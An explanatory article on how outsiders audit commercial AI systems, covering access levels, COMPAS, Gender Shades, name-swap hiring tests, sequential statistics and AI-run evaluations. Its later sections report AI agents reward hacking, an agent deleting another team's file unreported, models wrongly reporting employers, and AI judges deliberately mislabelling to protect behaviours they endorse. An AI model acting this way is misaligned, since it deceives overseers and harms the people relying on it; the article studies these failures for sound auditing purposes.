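# Auditing Commercial AI Systems from Outside: Methods of External Evaluation and the Mozilla Foundation's Work on Algorithmic Accountability

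## What it means to audit an AI system from outside

An AI audit is an independent check of a particular AI system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for what it finds. Courts use AI systems to score defendants, employers use them to screen applicants, and social media companies use them to choose what each user sees next. The firms that build these systems usually keep the code, training data and model private, so an outside auditor has to work from whatever reaches the public, such as a chatbot's answers or the scores in a county's files.

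Journalists, academics and campaign groups do much of this work, often with little money. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, has tried to turn their scattered efforts into a field. It ran a crowdsourced study of YouTube's recommendations and funded open-source developers. In 2022 one of its fellows, the computer scientist Deb Raji, began a project on the tools that auditors need.

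### What counts as an audit

Raji also helped write one of the more careful definitions of an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts a study as an audit if it independently assesses an identified target, measures that target against expectations the auditor has stated, and aims, openly or not, at accountability. Birhane and colleagues needed the definition to sort a large literature, in which 341 academic studies qualified. It excludes much of what people loosely call auditing.

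If a researcher trains a small loan-approval model on a public dataset and shows that a new technique narrows the gap between men and women, the study is not an audit. No bank uses the model, so the study has no target and nobody has to answer for the gap. A benchmark paper that ranks methods by a fairness score, without examining a product, is not an audit for the same reason. The study would be an audit, even if it never used the word, if the researcher tested a named bank's model against a written standard that applicants with the same finances should get the same answer, and published how often they did not.

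When a company will not open its product, an auditor may test an open-source component instead. This is a borderline case, but Birhane and colleagues accept it. They mention an audit of Proctorio, a program that watches students during remote exams, in which the auditor examined the open-source software it was built on. How well such findings apply to the product depends on how closely the component resembles it.

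Other writers define an audit more narrowly. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe an algorithm audit as repeated querying, which excludes studies of datasets or paperwork. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a verdict, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. Financial auditors work this way, and the stricter definition guards against sweeping conclusions from little evidence. It also lets a company decide whether anyone audits it, unless a law compels access.

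### Who is outside

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation it examines, and external if it does not. A company's own staff are therefore internal auditors, and so is a consultancy that it hires. An independent safety organisation that an AI company invites to test a model will normally have a contract too, which makes it an internal auditor, no matter how independent-minded its people or how damning its report. Birhane and colleagues accept this awkward result. Their own example of internal auditors is the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to engage.

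Papers on AI auditing differ in whom they call an "external" auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" to mean hired by the company. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, apply the term to both audit firms and campaign groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) avoids the word and uses numbered terms such as "third-party" instead.

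| | The company's own staff | An outside body under contract | An outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |

Below, "external auditor" means only an auditor with no contract, and "contracted evaluator" means an outside body under contract.

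The distinction matters because a contract that gives an auditor access can also limit what the auditor may examine or publish. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study by Raji and others of what AI auditing can learn from older kinds of auditing, cites clear precedents for auditors whose judgement suffered because the organisations they examined had selected, paid or employed them. External auditors avoid that pressure, but they struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods once the results are out.

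### Four kinds of access

An auditor's findings depend heavily on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. A hypothetical bank chatbot that tells customers whether they are likely to get a loan can illustrate them.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send the chatbot questions and read its answers. The auditor can still describe the same finances several hundred times under two different names and find out whether one name gets discouraging replies more often. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the words the model produces. The chatbot might answer "yes" to both customers, but with a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other. An auditor who saw only a handful of answers could easily miss that difference.

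White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activations as it works, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Here the auditor could look for an internal signal that tracks a customer's likely ethnicity, then alter that signal to see whether the advice changes. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including training data, documentation, code and the results of the company's own tests. This material might show that the bank's engineers had measured the gap between the two names before launch and released the chatbot anyway, which the auditor could not learn by questioning the chatbot.

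External auditors mostly have black-box access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, report that outside researchers and civil society typically have black-box access, "trusted" third parties grey-box access, and the company's own teams white-box access. Researchers disagree about how much this limits outside auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot separate a model from the filters around it, and that nobody can test more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, but they also see a strength in it, because an auditor who questions the system and records its answer can be certain that it behaved that way. They concede that such evidence cannot show what the developers intended.

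### From matched testers to online platforms

The method grew out of the fight against housing discrimination in the United States. Fair housing groups have used paired testing since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), published by the federal housing department, HUD. In a paired test, two people with equivalent finances, one black and one white, ask about the same home, and each records what the agent offers. HUD first used the technique nationwide in 1977. Its report *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) describes that study, in which about 300 white and 300 black testers asked about homes in matched pairs across 40 metropolitan areas.

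By 2012 the national study included 8,047 paired tests. White testers were 9 percentage points more likely than black testers to be told about more available rental units. An agent may treat two testers differently by chance, for example because a flat is rented in the hour between their visits. HUD therefore reports both a gross measure and a net measure, which is the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the other tester. The same problem arises with chatbots, which may give two different answers to the same question.

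Human testers also differ in more than race, and they usually know what the study is for. Written applications avoid both problems. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send about 15.

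Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning this kind of test on internet platforms. They saw that the job would change in the process. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of Google, which has lawyers. They set out five designs:

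- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. There was a precedent: in 1984 US regulators made airline reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria, after American Airlines had used its own system to push its own flights up the list. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that internet companies would disclose theirs, or that reading code without the data it runs on would reveal much.
- In a "noninvasive user audit", researchers survey ordinary users or collect what those users saw. It disturbs nothing, but memories are poor and causes are hard to establish.
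- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests. Sending a chatbot thousands of questions through its API, the interface through which programs use a company's model, is a close descendant.
- In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users. The researcher controls exactly how the fake users differ, at the price of deceiving the platform and running legal risks.
- In a crowdsourced audit, real people, paid or volunteering, do the testing.

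Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for a legal reason they found a little absurd. American computer-crime law might apply to a program acting as a user, but probably not to a person whom researchers had hired to act like a program. Crowdsourcing also partly returns to an older practice. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) note in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that the first audit studies often brought researchers together with the communities that discrimination affected, and that academic audits later moved away from those communities.

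### The stages of an audit, and the COMPAS dispute

Whatever its design, an audit follows a rough order. The auditor finds a possible harm, chooses a standard, gathers data, measures the system against the standard, reports the result and presses for change. Birhane and colleagues group these steps into four stages and note that not every audit goes through all of them. A standard can be as loose as a published set of AI principles or as exact as the American four-fifths rule in hiring, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. The best-known audit in the field suggests that the choice of standard matters, even though getting the data can take much more work.

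In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts were using such scores, but hardly anyone had checked them for racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scores from before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth, with a wrong match in roughly one case in 27. The reporters had even less than black-box access, because they could see COMPAS's outputs but had no control over its inputs.

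They then counted how often the tool was wrong over two years, treating any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

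ProPublica based its case on the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe defended its tool with the kind of comparison in the third row, arguing that defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate whether they were black or white. Statisticians call ProPublica's standard "error rate balance" and Northpointe's "predictive parity".

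A sensible reader might ask for a tool that meets both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this one could not. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high scorers who reoffend, FNR the share of its reoffenders who score low, and FPR the share of its non-reoffenders who score high. Then, for any tool whatever,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

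In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. By the equation, its FPR would be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants, and the difference in *p* accounts for the entire gap. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for numerical scores, except when the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

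*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way around this problem. It keeps the scores calibrated, so that a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, and then assigns the "high risk" labels by a separate rule that evens out the errors between the groups. The method worked on the COMPAS data. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to the labels, so "high risk" would mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

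So the same tool, on the same records, fails one reasonable standard and passes another. Vadlamani and colleagues take this as a lesson about specification, and it is hard to read it otherwise. ProPublica had set out to test whether COMPAS was biased, but "biased" turned out to have two meanings that gave different answers. An auditor who sees the numbers before choosing a standard can pick the one that gives the result he wants, and so can the company. Fixing the standard beforehand forces the auditor to argue for the choice before knowing whom it will favour, but it does not settle which standard is right. A defendant who would never have reoffended has most to fear from being wrongly flagged, while a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everybody.

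The standard even determines which mistakes in the data matter. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on but barely affects the error rates ProPublica used.

Both standards require a record of who went on to reoffend. An auditor who sends invented job applicants to a chatbot cannot have an equivalent record of job performance, because the applicants do not exist. The auditor can still compute the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the average decision or score a model gives them. Chouldechova thought this kind of equality was hard to justify for reoffending but well suited to employment. If the invented applicants differ only in their names, a gap too large to be due to chance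 is hard to attribute to anything else.

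## Testing a commercial model by sending it queries

The most common way to audit an AI product from outside is to send it questions and score the answers. The auditor picks a claim about the product, creates inputs that would show whether the claim is false, scores the responses, and works out how much of the result could be due to chance. This requires only black-box access, which for many products means a paid account.

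Suppose a company sells a language model for screening job applicants and advertises it as fair to everyone. An auditor can't test that claim as it stands, but can test the narrower claim that the model recommends a given résumé equally often whatever name is at the top. The auditor then has to change only the name. If two versions of a résumé also list different colleges, either difference could explain a gap in how often the model recommends them. The request sent with the résumé should resemble what an employer would write.

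The auditor must also decide in advance what counts as a recommendation. A yes or no is easy to score, but an employer may prefer a paragraph, and then someone has to judge whether "promising, with some gaps" is a yes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a yes one time and a no the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A careful auditor records the temperature, the model's version, the date and the full text of every request, so that others can repeat the test.

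Sending test questions to a commercial model also reveals them to the company that runs it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for testing proprietary systems protect the evaluator's privacy especially badly. The company could keep an auditor's questions and train its next model to do well on them, so auditors have good reason to hold some back.

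### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, the founding study of this kind, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. They suspected that the usual collections of test faces hid errors on darker-skinned people, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection, so a program could mislabel all of them and still score above 95%.

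Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist gave the final label. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The study classified faces only as female or male because the products did the same.

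The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. All three sold the feature through an API, and none published its accuracy on a standard test. The audit took place in April and May 2017.

| | Share of the faces | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
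|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. A customer who saw only the bottom row would miss this and think the products were decent. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin alone would also have made the pattern harder to see. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so dark skin alone doesn't explain its poor results on darker-skinned women.

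Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But their figures only make sense as the share of each group that the program mislabelled. Among the South African portraits, for example, Microsoft's program classified every man correctly, so all its "female" labels were correct, yet the paper reports an error rate of 23.8% for darker-skinned women. This mistake in the definition doesn't affect the finding.

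A more serious worry is that the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, so bad photographs might explain the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, since its parliament had good, consistent portraits and the widest spread of skin types. The pattern held there. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, while no other group had a rate above 5.7% on any of the programs. The comparison groups were small, though. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a program that makes no mistakes on 27 faces could still have a true error rate of around 10%.

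The full set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for that group has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points in either direction. That margin is far too wide to rank IBM against Face++, but the difference from lighter-skinned men is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

The study could not isolate the cause. The darker-skinned and lighter-skinned parliamentarians were different people, who could differ in more than skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. The cause hardly matters to a woman whom the program mislabels, but it matters a good deal to an engineer trying to fix the program. A follow-up study later checked whether the companies had fixed theirs.

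### Changing only the name

An auditor can get closer to the cause of a difference in a model's output with text than with photographs of politicians, because they can change a name and leave the rest of the text the same. Economists tested employers for discrimination this way by varying the names on résumés. Sending the résumés to a model instead costs far less per application.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent race and sex at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. At a plausible cut-off for hiring, these differences would change an applicant's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage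 points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) got a rather different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks made the request more realistic, by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared. Where there were gaps, the models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. This held for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models in the study.

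Both studies found an advantage for women, but their results for black men were opposite. The sets of models tested overlapped only partly, and the models gave scores in one study and made decisions about interviews in the other. Each result measures particular models doing a particular task, so neither establishes the bias of language models in general, or even of GPT-4o in general. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

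Names are only one of the cues an auditor can vary, and an audit that changes only names would miss bias triggered by other cues. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer an applicant's background from a college affiliation. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

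### The size of a gap and its margin of error

The usual measure in a test like this is the demographic parity gap. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, no single query can reveal it, because it is a difference between averages. For yes-or-no recommendations the averages are just proportions:

gap = *p*₁ − *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the share of résumés that the model recommends under the first name and *p*₂ the share under the second. Goyal and colleagues drop the sign, but it is wise to keep it until the end. An absolute value can never fall below zero, so even a perfectly fair model will seem to have a gap if the auditor takes the absolute value of a noisy estimate. With two separate sets of 400 résumés and recommendation rates a little under 60%, luck alone would produce an average gap of nearly 3 points.

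Now take an invented example. An auditor sends 400 résumés to a model, once under each of two names. The model recommends 248 under the first name (62%) and 220 under the second (55%), a gap of 7 points. If these were two separate samples of 400, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one repetition of the test to the next, would be

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/400 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/400] = √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45)/400] ≈ 0.035

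A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0 to 14 points. That range is too wide to show whether the model discriminates heavily or hardly at all.

But the samples are not separate. Each résumé went in twice, and the auditor can see what happened to it both times.

| | Recommended under the second name | Not recommended under the second name |
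|---|---|---|
| Recommended under the first name | 208 | 40 |
| Not recommended under the first name | 12 | 140 |

For 348 of the 400 résumés the name made no difference. Much of the uncertainty in the first calculation came from the fact that some résumés are strong and others weak, and pairing takes that out. Only the 52 split decisions carry information about the direction of the bias. Write *b* for the 40 that favoured the first name, *c* for the 12 that favoured the second and *n* for the 400 résumés. The standard error is then

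√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √(52 − 1.96)/400 ≈ 0.018

and the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.5 points. The auditor has halved the uncertainty without sending a single extra query, simply by keeping track of which answers belong together.

The 12 résumés that did better under the second name are probably the result of randomness in the model. The auditor can check by sending every résumé twice under the same name. If about 6% of the decisions flip, then roughly 24 of the 52 splits are noise, which HUD's paired tests also had. The net gap of 7 points remains, because random flips should favor each name about equally often.

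Whether a 7-point gap is too large depends on the standard. The second name's recommendation rate is 89% of the first's, well above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires, but the gap contradicts the advertised claim that names make no difference.

The interval is also limited to these two names, this wording and résumés like these. A name can suggest age or class as well as race, so an auditor needs dozens of names to draw conclusions about race. If the 400 résumés were 40 résumés sent ten times each, the formula above would greatly overstate the evidence, because ten answers about the same applicant are not independent.

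### Stopping early

Four hundred résumés may be more than the auditor needs. Queries cost money, and the company may notice them and close the account. The obvious shortcut is to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero.

Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when an auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant gap. If the model is fair, a 95% interval wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time when the auditor looks once. With ten evenly spaced looks, the auditor will wrongly find a gap about 19% of the time, and with enough looks a false finding is almost certain.

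Sequential tests solve the problem by requiring stronger evidence from the start. The idea goes back to quality control in the Second World War, and one modern version can be understood as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and ignores every résumé that gets the same answer under both names. For each remaining résumé, before seeing which name the model favoured, the auditor bets half the current total that it was the first. A correct guess increases the total by half, and a wrong one reduces it by half.

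If the names make no difference to the model's output, each of these bets is a fair coin toss. A gambler who bets on fair tosses can expect to break even and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. So the auditor can check the winnings after every bet, stop on reaching $20 and declare that the model favours the first name, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

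In the invented example, the auditor wins 40 bets and loses 12, which would turn the dollar into 1.5⁴⁰ × 0.5¹², or about $2,700. If the split decisions were spread evenly through the sample, the money would pass $20 after about 20 of them, or around 150 résumés. An auditor who doesn't know which name the model might favour can play both games at once, with 50 cents on each, and would stop after roughly 190 résumés. Either way, the test takes less than half the queries.

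Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for fairness audits in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. It suits products that keep changing. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor deployed systems continuously, because both users and models change after launch, and ordinary tests work poorly when a study has no planned end.

However, a test that stops as soon as the evidence looks strong will usually overstate the gap, because it tends to stop when chance has made the gap look larger than it is. An auditor who only wants to know whether there is a bias can stop at 150 résumés, but should keep going to estimate how large it is.

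### Tests written and scored by AI

A name-swap audit works because the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor testing whether a model will deceive its user or help cover up a fraud has many more possible conversations to cover, most of them many turns long. Writing and reading these by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly use other models for both.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is the best-known tool of this kind. A person writes a short description of a situation, such as an AI assistant working at a company that is hiding something. An "auditor" model then plays everyone except the model being tested, writing the user's messages and inventing the tools and files that the tested model can use, along with what they return. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A "judge" model then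 reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.

In Anthropic's first trial, Petri tested 14 models in 111 such situations. The trial revealed a behavior that few human auditors would have thought to test for: some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean.

Anthropic followed Petri with Bloom. The researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom generates many situations that might provoke it and estimates how often it occurs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red specifically to attack other models.

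Tools like Petri are better at finding problems than at comparing products. The auditor model adapts to what the target does, so two targets never get quite the same test, and there is no equivalent of the 400 matched résumés. Another difficulty is that the companies that build these tools also sell the models. Open-source code helps because outsiders can read it and run it on any model, but they still have to choose a judge model, and most available judges are those companies' products.

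Judges also make mistakes, and these do the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, and the judge catches 90% of the cheating but also wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs there are 100 cheats, of which the judge catches 90. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest runs. The auditor would report a cheating rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure, and more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false. If the auditor knows the judge's two error rates, the correction is simple:

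true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 1%

Somebody has to read transcripts to know the error rates. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a model review agents' transcripts for cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it against cases people had found by hand. It still treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, used a similar tool on older test data and had people confirm every successful cheat the tool reported. This check catches false alarms but not cheating that the tool missed.

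*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests for cheating without a judge, because human readers and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. The method plants shortcuts in a set of coding tasks and uses software to detect whether an agent has taken one. It can miss cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut.

All this assumes that the judge is trying to give correct labels. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which judges based on Anthropic's Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have helped to train away behaviour that the judge endorsed. This case study was designed to look for such failures, and an ordinary audit gives a judge no such motive. But the auditor cannot assume that a judge's mistakes are random, especially when the judge comes from the same family as the model being audited.

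In a name-swap audit, the auditor should delete the names before the judge reads anything, because a judge that can see them may add a bias of its own. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both groups, the errors only shrink the measured gap. With the error rates above, a true gap of 7 points would show up as about 6.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating by agents

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on commercial models. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, covering topics such as how easily users can persuade a model to help with chemical weapons. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures "reward hacking", which means getting a good score on a task by cheating.

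*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A model's score is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

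| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra is larger than any plausible margin of error. The order near the top is much less certain. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. With only 25 scenarios, the average can also hide differences in behavior that would matter to a company using the agent. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the task.

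Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but outsiders then have to trust the company about what the scenarios contain and whether it has classed them fairly. Some people, for example, would class deleting the other team's file as carelessness. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment for free, so others can at least reanalyse the scores.

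Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a company publishes about a new model. Gray Swan is also working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did very badly on one of the tracker's other tests.

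So Gray Swan acts like an external auditor when it runs the tracker and like a contracted evaluator in the rest of its business. A developer near the bottom of the table may be a current or prospective customer, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. It also has a reason to make AI hazards look serious, since it sells tests for them and protection against them. Neither incentive shows that the scores are wrong, and the firm did publish an unfavorable figure of 62.8% for a Google model. But a second group with its own scenarios and no such customers would make the ranking much more convincing.

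### What a set of queries can miss

A test of a few hundred queries will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. If an auditor sends *n* independent queries and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 400 queries without a failure, that is 0.75%, or 7,500 failures a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations. The auditor would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. Tools like Petri improve the odds by searching for failures, but finding one this way does not show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

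A model's rate of cheating may also depend on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Agents based on the same models had rarely cheated when they worked alone. A tracker that tests agents one at a time could therefore give an accurate score that is a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team, and many companies now use models in teams.

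An auditor can respond by deliberately varying the wording and setting of the queries and reporting how much the results vary, as Karvonen and Marks did when they added a company's name and culture to a bare request. This multiplies the number of queries, which is reasonable when estimating a fairness gap, since Goyal and colleagues found in simulations that more data and computing power improved the estimate more than deeper access to the model did.

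Sending more queries does not help if the audit tests a different product from the one the public uses. Most of the audits described here used an API, because a program can send thousands of requests that way and the auditor controls the settings. The public mostly uses apps and websites, where the company typically adds hidden instructions to each conversation and may also add web search, filters and a memory of earlier chats. Anthropic, for example, publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude in its own apps and notes that they do not apply to the API. A model that treats two names alike through the API might treat them differently in an app where it has access to a user's past conversations, or the app's instructions might remove a bias found through the API.

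It is safest to test the version the claim is about. A company that builds a résumé screener probably uses the API, so the auditor should test the API. To check a claim about what teenagers see in a chatbot app, the auditor has to use the app, which is slower and gives less control, and then repeat a sample of the questions through the API to see whether the answers match. Even that comparison assumes that the company serves the model it advertises and treats the auditor like any other user.

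## Studying feeds and adverts with test accounts and scraping

To study systems that personalise what they show, an auditor has to vary the user. An auditor can test a résumé screener by changing the name on a résumé and submitting it again, but a TikTok feed has no submitted text to change. The app chooses each video partly from what the user has already watched, so two people who open it at the same moment see different things. YouTube's recommendations, search results and adverts also depend on who is looking.

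Sock-puppet audits use automated accounts to study feeds. In one of the largest recent examples, a team at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus tested whether TikTok treated the two main American parties alike before the 2024 presidential election. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, and *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

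### Creating and training the accounts

For *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, researchers opened 21 new TikTok accounts every week from the end of April to early November 2024, using 21 phones of the same model. Each phone reported a false GPS position in New York, Texas or Georgia and connected through a server in the same state. The researchers report that they ran these servers themselves because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of a commercial service. After each run they wiped the phones so that nothing from one account could affect the next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided faking locations by running its test accounts on machines inside the country.

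The training then lasted a day. In each state, three accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and three watched up to 400 from Republican ones. The team had matched the two sets of channels by followers and likes so that their videos would be about equally popular. The last three accounts, all in Georgia, had no training and served as controls.

Training a test account can fail, and an auditor who doesn't check may mistake the failure for an even-handed feed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that, in a pilot, passively watching partisan videos did not give the accounts a political feed. The researchers then had the accounts run searches as well, and inspected the recommendations to see whether TikTok had inferred the intended leaning. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts only watched videos, but their feeds did diverge from those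 of the control accounts.

For the next six days each account watched whatever the "For You" page served, ten videos at a time, with an hour's pause after each batch to avoid TikTok's bot detection. Three language models then read the transcripts and voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only 23% of the distinct videos had transcripts, so the method missed messages carried by pictures or music.

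Finally, the team paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, cut both records to the length of the shorter, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each. Of 567 runs, 323 remained. TikTok had detected some of the bots, and others had lost their internet connection, including the Texas phones for several weeks in July and August, when nobody was available to fix them.

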